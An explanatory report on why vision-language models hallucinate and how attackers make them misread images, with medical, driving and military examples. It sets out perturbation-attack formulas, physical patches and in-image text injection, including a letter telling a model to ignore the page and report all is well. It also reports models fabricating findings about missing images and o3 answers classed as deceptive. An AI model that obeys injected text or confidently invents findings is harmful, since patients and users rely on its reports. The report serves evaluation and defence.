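# Hallucination and Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Healthcare, Autonomous Systems and Defence

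## What are vision-language models, and what makes a use of them safety-critical?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph and the question "What is happening here?", it writes a description. Given a chest X-ray and a request for a report, it writes text that reads like a radiologist's report. Some VLMs produce other text-like output, such as a driving plan for a car. Hospitals, carmakers and armed forces are now trying these models on work where a mistake can injure or kill someone. The models sometimes describe things that are not in the image, and people can deliberately alter an image to cause this.

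### From picture to sentence

Most VLMs have the three parts listed in *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), the technical description of an openly published model: a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) explain how these parts fit together.

The encoder divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch looks like. The projector, a small connecting network, converts these vectors into the kind that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted patches and the user's question as one sequence. In Lee and colleagues' words, it handles the patches "exactly as if they were token embeddings". A token is a word or a piece of a word, and its embedding is the vector that represents it inside the model.

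Write $E$ for the encoder, $P$ for the projector, $x$ for the image and $q$ for the question. The image enters the language model as $Z = P(E(x))$, and the probability of an answer $a$ is a product over its tokens:

$$p(a \mid x, q) = \prod_t p(a_t \mid Z, q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

A vision-language model writes its answer one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides this work into a "prefill" stage, in which the model processes the image and the question, and a "decode" stage, in which it generates the answer. Once a draft X-ray report contains the words "there is a right-sided", the next token depends on those words as well as on the image.

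The language model is by far the largest part. In the main system that Lee and colleagues built, the encoder has about 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion. They trained only the projector, whereas most developers now train the encoder and the language model together. On MMMU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice exam questions with pictures, their system scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them. Random guessing would have scored 12.2%. Some of the questions can presumably be answered from their wording alone. Still, a VLM can produce a plausible answer about a picture it never received, so a fluent answer is not evidence that the model used the image.

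Older medical and automotive systems are mostly image classifiers and object detectors, which choose from a fixed list of categories. A detector also marks where each object lies in the image. A classifier with two possible outputs, "pneumothorax" and "no finding", can go wrong only by choosing the wrong one. A VLM can write any sentence, so it can describe the size and position of a finding or answer a follow-up question, but it can also invent the finding or its details.

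*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) compared the two designs on 856 chest X-rays, 153 of them normal. One of the six models tested, BiomedCLIP, matches an image against a list of findings. It named a finding that was not there in 7.6% of its outputs on the normal X-rays, compared with 43.4% to 89.1% for the five models that write free text. These figures come from keyword matching, and the size of the gap depends on the counting method. When Wang and Li had a language model grade the outputs instead, it found a clinically dangerous error in 32.8% of BiomedCLIP's answers on the same normal X-rays. BiomedCLIP also made errors on 81.1% of the X-rays with exactly one finding, even though its fixed list limits what it can invent.

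### Hallucination, fabrication and omission

A hallucination is output that the image does not support. Fabrication means stating an object, finding or detail that is not in the image, such as reporting a collapsed lung on a normal X-ray. Omission means leaving out something that the image shows and the task requires, such as describing the heart and ribs of a patient with a collapsed lung without mentioning the lung.

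Researchers disagree about whether omissions are hallucinations. *OmniHallu* (2026) calls an output hallucinated if it contains any claim that the input contradicts or does not support. Under that definition, "the lungs are clear" is a hallucination when the X-ray shows a collapsed lung, but a report that doesn't mention the lungs is not. Wang and Li count both as hallucinations. Of the 44,888 errors they catalogued, 50% were fabrications, 30% were omissions, and the rest were other errors, such as placing a real finding on the wrong side of the body. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) extends the term to conflicts with established knowledge of the world, so a model that read the X-ray correctly but wrongly explained what a pneumothorax is would also be hallucinating.

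Hallucination rates depend heavily on which errors are counted. If omissions don't count, a model that reports almost nothing will have a very low rate. A published rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what was counted.

### Three causes of the same wrong sentence

A VLM shown a normal chest X-ray might write, "There is a right-sided pneumothorax." A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung collapse. Doctors often treat a serious one by inserting a tube through the chest wall to drain the air. At least three things could cause the VLM's false report.

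A model can be wrong even when the image is good. Wang and Li measured such errors on normal X-rays. The models most often fabricated common findings, such as a hazy area in the lung or fluid around it. A false pneumothorax is not the typical error, but Wang and Li single it out because it could lead a doctor to insert a chest tube that the patient does not need.

The image may also have an accidental flaw. When hospital staff X-ray a patient in bed, they slide the imaging cassette behind the patient's back, and loose skin can fold against it. *Thoracic abnormal air collections in patients in the intensive care unit*, a radiology review, lists such folds among the things that mimic a pneumothorax. Movement and electronic noise can also mislead a model. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) took 100 normal and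 100 diseased images of each of three kinds and added simulated motion, noise, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation. Once motion was added, models labelled as diseased some normal images that they had previously read correctly. Mild flaws reduced average accuracy on chest X-rays, originally only about 60%, by roughly a tenth. When the flaws made an X-ray unreadable, the models flagged the poor quality just 11.5% of the time.

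Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models that are now old, and newer systems may do better. In 2026, Lee and colleagues found that moderate noise and moderate changes in image brightness and colour caused no clear overall drop in score on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, though extreme noise lowered their system's score by 21 percentage points. But performance on exam questions is a poor guide to how well a model detects faint lines on an X-ray, so this result does not show whether newer systems do better on medical images.

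On the road, fog, glare and motion blur do the same kind of damage. *Value-Guided Iterative Refinement and the DIQ-H Benchmark for Evaluating VLM Robustness* (Wan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes blur, sensor noise and video compression as "adversarial" conditions. The word is misleading because no adversary is involved, and it is better kept for deliberate acts.

The remaining possibility is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the model gives a wrong answer. The alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this on almost exactly the case described here. They trained a classifier to separate chest X-rays with a pneumothorax from those with no finding, and it was right 94.9% of the time. They then used the classifier's own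 parameters to compute a tiny change to each image. Accuracy fell to zero, and the average confidence of the wrong answers was 100%. When they computed the changes on a separately trained classifier of the same design, the original classifier's accuracy still fell to 15.1%.

That system was a classifier, not a VLM, but VLMs have the same weakness. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that slight changes to images, made without access to the model's parameters, caused GPT-5.4 to describe the images incorrectly in 81.7% of trials. The attack aimed to produce any wrong description. Making a model write a particular false sentence, such as the one about the pneumothorax, is harder.

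A doctor who reads the sentence cannot tell which of these things happened, but the difference matters for testing. Trials on ordinary X-rays measure how often the model errs on its own, and trials on blurred or noisy ones measure how badly accidental flaws affect it. A model can do well in both and still fail against an attacker, who searches for an alteration that causes an error. Finlayson and colleagues point out that adversarial examples occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, so random noise will hardly ever produce one.

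Jailbreaks are a different problem from attacks that make a model misread its input, although news reports often treat them as the same. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get round the restrictions on a model's output, for example to obtain instructions for making a weapon. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classes this as "misuse enablement" and uses "integrity violation" for an attack that forces a system to perform its intended task wrongly. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, and the model may have read the image correctly, whereas the user and the patient are both victims when somebody tampers with an X-ray. A model can refuse every forbidden request and still wrongly report a collapsed lung.

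### What makes a use safety-critical

A use of a VLM is safety-critical when a wrong answer can do serious harm to people before anyone corrects it. The danger depends more on the use than on the model. The same VLM can caption holiday photographs, where a mistake does little harm, and read X-rays in an emergency department. How safety-critical a use is depends on how severe the harm can be, whether it is reversible, how much time there is to catch the error, and whether somebody has a reason to cause the error.

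A case with no AI in it shows how the first three of these combine. *A Case of Pseudo-pneumothorax with Complications* (Niazi, Minko and colleagues, 2018) describes a 75-year-old man who was under anaesthetic for an appendix operation when a radiologist telephoned the operating room to report a right-sided pneumothorax. His circulation was stable, but because he was on a ventilator, the team put a catheter into his chest as a precaution. Half an hour after he came off the ventilator, he was coughing blood, and then his heart stopped. Staff needed 15 minutes to restart it. A later scan showed that the catheter ran through the lung, with bleeding along its path. When the radiologist looked at the X-ray again, he or she identified a skin fold rather than a pneumothorax.

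The patient regained consciousness, and we can't tell from one case how common such accidents are. Niazi and colleagues note that nobody knows how often a false finding of pneumothorax leads to treatment. But a VLM might write the same words that the team in the operating room received. The team had little reason to wait, though an ultrasound or CT scan could have revealed the mistake beforehand.

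As for the fourth feature, Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2018 that the motive in healthcare would be money. In their hypothetical scenarios, insurers paid for a procedure only when software confirmed the diagnosis, so a dishonest doctor could alter the image to get paid, and a dishonest insurer could alter it to avoid paying. For vehicles, Vassilev and colleagues mention cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into the oncoming lane and made recognition software mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. That software was of the older kind that detects and classifies objects. In war the motive already exists, because armies have long tried to deceive the people watching them.

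| Sector | Severity of harm | Can anyone undo it? | Time to correct | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Usually one patient per error; can be fatal | Sometimes: a repeat scan does little damage, a misplaced catheter may do a lot | Minutes to days | Possible, mainly for money |
| Vehicles and robots | Injury or death of passengers and bystanders | Rarely, after a collision | Often seconds or less | Possible; anyone can reach a road sign |
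| Armed forces | Deaths of civilians or soldiers, possibly many at once | No, after a strike | Seconds to days, depending on the task | Expected |

Risk varies widely within each row. Drafting a report that a radiologist checks the next morning is far safer than producing a reading that is phoned into an operating room, and sorting archived satellite photographs is safer than identifying a vehicle minutes before a strike.

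In a moving car, a clear video frame soon follows a blurred one, but a VLM may not correct the mistake it made on the blurred frame. Wan and colleagues showed VLMs degraded frames and then clean ones from the same video. The best performer, a version of GPT-4o, eventually corrected 78.5% of its errors, and the worst corrected 38.9%. Newer models may recover more often.

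## Why do these models describe things that are not in the image?

A VLM can report a microphone that is not there because the image is only one of the things that determine its next word. At each step the model computes

$$p(y_t \mid \text{image}, \text{prompt}, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the next token and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens it has already written. The prompt and the half-finished sentence often suggest an answer by themselves, because the model learned in training what usually follows such words. If the image adds little, or the model makes little use of it, the words decide.

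### When the text outweighs the picture

Take a photograph of a speaker at a podium with no microphone, and the question "Is there a microphone?" Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, splits the odds of "yes" against "no" into two factors:

$$\frac{p(\text{yes} \mid \text{image}, \text{text})}{p(\text{no} \mid \text{image}, \text{text})} = \frac{p(\text{yes} \mid \text{text})}{p(\text{no} \mid \text{text})} \times \frac{p(\text{image} \mid \text{yes}, \text{text})}{p(\text{image} \mid \text{no}, \text{text})}$$

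The first factor on the right is the text prior, the odds of "yes" before looking at the image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior probability of "yes" is 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. If the area near the speaker's mouth is blurred, the image might be only four times as likely without a microphone as with one. The odds are then 19 to 4, so "yes" still has a probability of 83%. If the image were sharp and 100 times as likely without a microphone, that probability would fall to 16%.

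A VLM's output can shift in the same way, although the model does not perform this multiplication as a separate step. The 83% might be a fair estimate for blurred photographs of podiums in general, but the user sees only "Yes, there is a microphone," without that figure.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, give an example that looks like the effect of a text prior. They showed a model a clock with an unreadable time and asked what time it was. The model answered "approximately 10:10". When they pressed harder, it gave the same time and added that clock advertisements often use it. The model generated that explanation too, so it doesn't prove where the answer came from, but 10:10 is what one would expect from a model trained on many advertisements.

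Training does not remove such habits, and Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer a mathematical reason. Training reduces a penalty, called the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores images altogether. Ahmed and colleagues prove that their losses differ by exactly

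$$I(A; V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

where $A$ is the answer, $V$ the image, $Q$ the question and $H$ a measure of uncertainty. The difference is the amount that the image tells you about the answer once you know the question. If 95% of the microphone questions in the training data have the answer "yes", a model can gain at most 0.29 bits per question by looking at the photographs. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, it could gain up to 1 bit. So the more predictable the questions are, the less training does to make the model look.

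Many questions have predictable answers. Ahmed and colleagues collected questions from ten fields, including radiology, microscopy and scanned documents. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, since only one of the five models had to be right.

A model may have more than one way of answering without using the image. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose in *Mirage Probes* that it sometimes relies on the wording alone and sometimes builds a false image internally, then answers as though it had been given one. They compared answers that stayed the same when they removed the image with answers to reworded questions where the model, without the image, responded that it could not tell. A simple classifier reading the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-32B distinguished the two with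 96% accuracy on radiology questions, which contain few verbal clues, and 79% on exam questions, which contain more. The researchers interpret this gap as a sign of two mechanisms, but did not test this by intervening in the model. Their labels are also indirect, since a model that uses an image properly may give the same answer it would have guessed without it.

### Objects that usually go together

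Captions that mention a podium often also mention a microphone. A model trained on them is therefore more likely to predict "microphone" after "podium", even when the photograph doesn't show one. When Yifan Li and colleagues introduced a test called POPE in 2023, the models of the time did worst on absent objects that often appear alongside the objects in the picture.

*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used computer-generated scenes that suggest an object that is not there. One showed a speaker at a podium without a microphone. When asked neutrally, a model correctly answered that there was no microphone. When told to scan for small or partly hidden microphones, it said there was one and gave as evidence "Podium surface, likely a microphone is integrated there."

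Not all newer models make this mistake. Several of the nine that Jiang and colleagues tested almost never reported the absent objects, however insistent the prompt was, yet the same models often invented names and times. Nobody counted objects in the training data for this experiment, so the results show that context can mislead a model, but not that co-occurrence in training was the cause.

### Detail that the encoder loses

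The language model receives only $Z$, the output of the encoder and projector, not the image itself. If two images produce the same $Z$, the model must assign each answer the same probability for both images, even if a person could easily tell them apart.

Small details are the most likely to be lost when an image is encoded. If software shrinks a chest X-ray from 3,000 pixels across to 448 before encoding it, a line three pixels wide, such as the edge of a collapsed lung, becomes less than half a pixel wide. Even without shrinking, an encoder may have learned to represent only what a picture is about. In 2024, Shengbang Tong and colleagues found pairs of visibly different photographs that CLIP, a widely used encoder, represented as nearly identical. Leading VLMs often failed simple questions about the differences.

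Lost detail explains why a model lacks the information to answer correctly, but not why it answers anyway. Ben-Levi and colleagues searched the encoder, the projector and the language model for signs of whether an answer depended on the image. They found them only in the language model, which suggests that the tendency to answer anyway arises there.

### Training that rewards an answer

Most training examples pair a question with an image that answers it, so they never teach a model to respond "I can't tell from this image." Ahmed and colleagues tested how much this matters by fine-tuning (briefly retraining) copies of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on different sets of examples. They asked each copy questions alongside a blank image, a wrong image from the same field (such as another patient's X-ray), or a wrong image from a different field. The table gives the percentage of questions that were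 answered as if the image supported them.

| Fine-tuning examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the released model) | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| Correct images only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 96.4 |
| Correct images, plus refusals of unanswerable questions about them | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 77.3 |
| Correct images, plus refusals for blank images | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 61.1 |
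| Correct images, plus refusals for blank and wrong images | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 6.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on good data more than doubled the unsupported answers. Teaching the model to refuse in general helped only a little, and teaching it to recognise blank images did almost nothing to stop it answering questions about wrong images. The copy in the last row learned to decline when the image was blank or wrong, but it also declined 22.2% of the questions that came with the correct image.

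An AI judge produced these figures, and it was too strict. When people checked a sample, they agreed with only about 60% of the errors it flagged. The true rates are therefore probably lower, but the five model versions covered by the human check kept the same ranking.

Scoring can reward guessing as well. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues this using a test of factual questions without images. The model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, and the later gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o4-mini was right on 24% of all questions and wrong on 75%, while the later model was right on 22% and wrong on 26%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

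### Early mistakes that carry forward

Once a model has written "There is a right-sided", it has almost no way to finish the sentence truthfully if the X-ray is normal. The next word might be "pneumothorax" or "effusion" (fluid around the lung), and either would be wrong. The model bases its next words on what it has already written, much as it does on what the user wrote. In 2023, Muru Zhang and colleagues found that text-only models that began with a wrong "yes" or "no" then supported it with false statements, many of which the models identified as false when asked about them separately.

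The same thing can happen across a conversation. In December 2025, Wan and colleagues tested this with DIQ-H, the benchmark of degraded video described earlier. The model answers a series of questions as the video plays. In some sequences clean frames follow the damaged ones, and in others the damage comes late or intermittently.

Hallucination rates ranged from 15.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 31.4% for Phi-3-Vision. Scores for how consistent the answers stayed over time ranged from 29.8% to 72.8%. The recovery rates given earlier show that many errors continued after the damaged frames ended.

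These numbers are less reliable than they look. Wan and colleagues produced the reference answers automatically, and 83.3% of them were correct when checked against human-verified labels. The benchmark also increases the damage to the images when a model makes mistakes, so weaker models may have faced harder tests. We cannot tell from the experiment whether a persistent error comes from the model's earlier answers or from the damaged frames, which may still be in its input. Deleting the earlier answers and asking again would help to separate the two.

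### How researchers count hallucinations

Anna Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the best-known early measure, CHAIR, in 2018. It compares the objects in a caption with a list of those in the image:

$$\text{CHAIR} = \frac{\text{number of mentioned objects that are absent from the image}}{\text{number of objects mentioned}}$$

If a caption mentions a speaker, a podium, a banner and a microphone, and only the microphone is missing from the image, the CHAIR score is 25%. CHAIR ignores omissions, sizes and positions. A report that puts a real pneumothorax on the wrong side would get a perfect score, and a surgeon acting on it might drain the healthy side of the chest.

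POPE replaces captions with yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects in the image. The rest are about absent objects from three groups: random objects, objects that are common in the dataset, and objects that often appear with those in the picture. The last group is the hardest, because a model that relies on context will answer yes. The answers are easy to mark, but the test only covers what the tester thinks to ask. A radiologist may worry most about a finding that the model adds unprompted in the middle of a report. Jiang and colleagues add that objects in ordinary photographs may be half hidden, so even the correct answer can be debatable.

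Expected calibration error measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The tester sorts $n$ answers into $M$ groups by confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, its error is 0.20. A model that was 70% confident in all 100 would have an error of zero, yet its confidence would give a doctor no help in finding the 30 wrong answers. The measure also gives a trivial mistake the same weight as a dangerous one.

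It is also unclear how to measure the model's confidence. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that token probabilities tend to be too high. Asking the model how confident it is is no more reliable. In the podium example, the model reported 95% confidence both when it said that the microphone was absent and when it said that it was present.

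All three measures rely on the image containing the answer. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 examines what a model does when the answer is missing from the image.

### Pressing for an answer about an unreadable image

Hong and colleagues built Ghost-100 in January 2026. It contains 600 computer-generated images in six categories, such as badges with illegible names and clocks with unreadable times. Each image comes with five prompts of increasing force. For a badge, the mildest asks whether the name is clearly visible, the second asks the model to try to transcribe it, and the strongest demands the name at once and forbids refusal. Any specific name or time the model gives counts as a hallucination.

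Hong and colleagues tested three small open models. In all three, fabrication rose sharply from the first prompt level to the second but later dipped, at the third level for Qwen3-VL-8B, the fourth for Qwen2-VL-7B and the fifth for MiniCPM-V 2.6. The researchers suggest that aggressive wording triggers refusals that developers trained into the models for safety. One reply to the harshest prompt fits this explanation, with the model declining to give the name on an illegible badge because doing so might "compromise privacy and security". The scoring rules count any refusal as correct, although this one implies that there was a name to read.

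Jiang and colleagues extended the benchmark in April 2026 to 800 images and nine open models. Qwen3-VL-8B's hallucination rate rose from 21.38% under the mildest prompt to 37.62% under the strongest, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose from 23.12% to 41.75%. The paper gives conflicting averages for some other models.

The study attributes these changes to tone alone, which goes too far. The first prompt asks a yes/no question about visibility and the second asks for a transcription, so the task changes too. In the missing-object scenes, the strongest prompt tells the model to answer "present" unless it is completely certain that the object is absent, so a model can answer "present" because it is following the instruction, regardless of what it detected in the image. Some of the images are also faulty. Only 717 of the 800 passed an automatic check, which failed 22% of the scenes in which a person's behaviour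 implies an object.

Prompts that aren't hostile can also have a large effect. When Ahmed and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly, its rate of unsupported answers on blank and wrong images rose from 44.7% to 89.9%. Such instructions are common in practice because software that processes a model's output often needs a short answer in a fixed format.

### Taking the image away

The simplest test is to ask about an image without sending one. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) did this with 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the best available in late 2025. On average, they described the non-existent image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate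 for most models rose to 90–100%.

The models gave detailed answers about missing images. GPT-5 named kidney when asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro answered ninety-eight when asked to count the people in a missing photograph of a crowd. Gemini 3 Pro was also asked 200 times to diagnose each of five kinds of missing medical image, and most of the diagnoses it invented were diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this is because people tend to collect and publish images that show something noteworthy. The prompt in the repeated-request experiment falsely stated that an image was attached, which makes the mistake more excusable, but the test also more closely resembles what happens when an upload fails unnoticed.

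Asadi and colleagues found that the same models detected missing images more often in the companies' chat applications than through the programming interfaces that hospitals and other businesses would build on. Developers have since replaced these models, so current rates may differ.

Training can reduce the problem considerably. OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about scientific charts and classified 87% of the responses from its o3 model as deceptive, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. It had trained the newer model on tasks with missing inputs and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. The lower rate is hard to reconcile with the high rates that Asadi and colleagues report for the same generation of models, unless the improvement depends on the kind of question or on how long the model reasons before it answers.

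Answering without an image also inflates test scores. When Asadi and colleagues withheld the images from six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The researchers then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. On a microscopy benchmark, that left 240 of 1,042 questions. GPT-5.1 had scored 61.5% on the full set, but it scored 15.4% on the remaining questions with the images restored, below the roughly 20% expected from choosing at random among five options. The remaining questions are probably harder than average, but GPT-5.1 had also answered them incorrectly from the text alone, and adding the images seldom led it to the correct answer.

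## How can someone make a model misread an image on purpose?

An attacker can make a VLM far more likely to give wrong answers, and can sometimes choose those answers, by altering an image or something that a camera will photograph. The difficulty depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can change and wants. A model might withstand a stranger who can only hang a poster on a wall, yet fail against an employee who can edit the files it receives.

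### The attacker's knowledge, reach and aim

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how changing any pixel would affect the answer. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters but may be able to send the model test images.

An attacker who controls a digital file can set every pixel exactly, but one who can only put an object in front of a camera has much less control, because distance, lighting and the camera itself affect how the object looks. An attacker can also work indirectly, by publishing a picture online and waiting for an assistant that searches the web to retrieve it and pass it to a VLM.

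An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, whereas a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. For a photograph of a speaker at a podium, an untargeted attack would succeed if the model described a kitchen, but a targeted attack might need the model to report a microphone.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) assume an attacker who wants the model to give any wrong answer, knows everything about the model, and can change each pixel by a limited amount but cannot alter the question.

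### Small changes spread over the whole image

The textbook version of the attack is an optimisation problem. Write $x$ for the image, $q$ for the question, $a$ for the correct answer and $\delta$ for the change that the attacker adds. In the notation used here, the formulation that Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) give in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* is

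$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, q, a), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x, q, a) = -\log p(a \mid x, q)$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which training reduces by adjusting the model's parameters. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to increase the loss. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $a$ with the desired false answer and minimises the loss instead.

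The condition $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ means that no single value can change by more than $\varepsilon$. A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. A budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ lets the attacker change each number by up to 8, about 3% of the range, so a value of 128 could end up anywhere between 120 and 136. Most people wouldn't notice this in an ordinary photograph, but a budget of 16/255, which many recent studies use, can leave visible grain on smooth areas such as sky.

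Small changes can matter because there are so many of them. An image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 colour values. Suppose moving any value by one step changes the loss by the same tiny amount, up or down depending on the direction. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is only about $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ times the single effect. An attacker who knows the right direction for each value can make all 150,528 effects add up, so the total is about 388 times larger than with random changes of the same size. Real models don't behave this simply, but the calculation shows why an attack differs from random noise.

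*Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (Banerjee and Saifuddin, 2026) compares the effects of optimised image changes and random noise. Optimised changes of at most 4/255 cut the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, from 63.1% to 42.8% on GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs. Random noise within the same limit had almost no effect.

The attack reduced accuracy more on questions about how objects relate to each other (from 57.3% to 35.9%) than on questions about which objects are present (from 85.7% to 70.0%). In one example, LLaVA-1.5 still answered correctly that a photograph contained no cherries or peaches, but its answer about whether the biscuit was to the left of a banana changed to an incorrect "no". Checking only that a description names the right objects would miss such an error.

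An attacker may also want the model to leave an object out of its description. In *Do Not Leave a Gap*, Guesmi and Shafique (2026) altered images so that the encoder represented a chosen object much like the background around it. In white-box tests on three older models, the object disappeared from 89% to 98% of the descriptions. The descriptions still included 77% to 86% of the objects the models had originally mentioned. The perturbation budget was large, about 51/255.

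Earlier methods suppressed the object's representation instead, and the models often invented something in its place. In one case, the model left the person out of its description and added a fire hydrant. Guesmi and Shafique argue that models fill gaps in the visual evidence with plausible objects. This explanation would fit what models do when the whole image is missing, but the numbers behind it are doubtful. In 23 of 24 results for attacked images, the hallucination rate is exactly 100% minus the share of objects kept, although the paper's definitions of the two measures should not produce this pattern.

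### Patterns that must survive the camera

An adversarial patch can look as strange as the attacker likes, but it covers only part of the scene. In 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues printed a colourful sticker that made an image classifier label a banana as a toaster when they placed the sticker beside it.

Changes computed for one digital file rarely survive printing and photography. The printer shifts the colours, the lens blurs fine detail, and the camera may see the patch from the side or in shadow. The attacker therefore optimises the pattern over many simulated views:

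$$\max_{r} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(A_t(x, r), q, a)\bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the patch, $A_t$ places it in the scene at the distance, angle and brightness given by $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ averages over $t$. In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues used this approach to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from most viewpoints.

Physical attacks are harder than digital ones because the pattern has to work from many positions, so it can't rely on details visible from only one. Distance also limits how much of the pattern's detail the camera records. A camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view records a 60-centimetre sign as about 100 pixels across from 10 metres away, but only about 20 from 50 metres. The model may then shrink the image, losing more detail. The sticker and the turtle fooled classifiers, so they show that physical attacks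 can work, but not how often a patch would fool a VLM.

### Writing that the model reads

The simplest attack is to write something false where the model will see it, which requires no optimisation. This can mislead VLMs because they learn to read labels, signs and documents. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a handwritten note with the word "iPod" on an apple. CLIP, an encoder that can also classify a picture by matching it against a list of labels, identified the apple as an iPod with 99.7% confidence.

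In-image text injection can supply false evidence, as the note on the apple did, or give an instruction. For example, a scanned letter might contain a line instructing the model to ignore the rest of the page and report that everything is in order. Since the image and the question reach the language model as one sequence, the basic architecture doesn't force it to treat the user's words as commands and the words in the picture only as content. Developers can train a model to make this distinction, but training doesn't guarantee that it always will.

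A developer also cannot simply make the model ignore writing, because the model should use some of it, such as the word on a stop sign or the letter that marks the left side of an X-ray.

The attacker doesn't need the model's parameters or much computing power, only a reasonable guess at what someone will ask the model to do. Large letters also survive printing, resizing and compression much better than tiny pixel changes. But people can read the text too, unless it is faint, very small, or on a page that nobody opens.

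### How much accuracy open models lose

Published figures for the same model and budget can differ enormously because they depend on how hard the tester tried. The table shows white-box results on general-purpose questions, as percentages of correct answers.

| Study | Model | Questions | Budget | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | VQA v2 | 8/255 | 87.4 | 79.0 |
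| Fox and colleagues | Llama 3.2 Vision | VQA v2 | 8/255 | 42.8 | 33.0 |
| Malik and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | VQA v2 | 8/255 | 75.5 | 26.3 |
| Malik and colleagues, stronger attack | LLaVA-1.5-7B | VQA v2 | 8/255 | 75.5 | 0 |
| Banerjee and Saifuddin | LLaVA-1.5-7B | GQA | 4/255 | 63.1 | 42.8 |
| Banerjee and Saifuddin | Gemma 4 | GQA | 4/255 | 56.3 | 42.2 |
| Banerjee and Saifuddin | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Spatial-MM | 4/255 | 44.3 | 41.5 |
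| Banerjee and Saifuddin | Gemma 4 | Spatial-MM | 4/255 | 75.3 | 61.1 |

Altering the images in VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs, reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 8 percentage points in a study by Fox and colleagues and to zero in one by Malik and colleagues. The two studies used different sizes of the model, but that is unlikely to explain the gap. Fox and colleagues searched for each harmful change to an image in at most 30 steps, while Malik and colleagues took 100. In their stronger attack, Malik and colleagues also targeted several acceptable answers to each question and attacked the remaining images again with more precise arithmetic. Fox and colleagues marked leniently, accepting any answer that contained a human answer or formed part of one.

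Their other results also suggest that the search missed many harmful changes. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the entire picture, yet LLaVA still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. Even allowing for questions the model can answer without the picture, the 79.0% in the table is best read as an upper limit on its accuracy against a more determined attacker.

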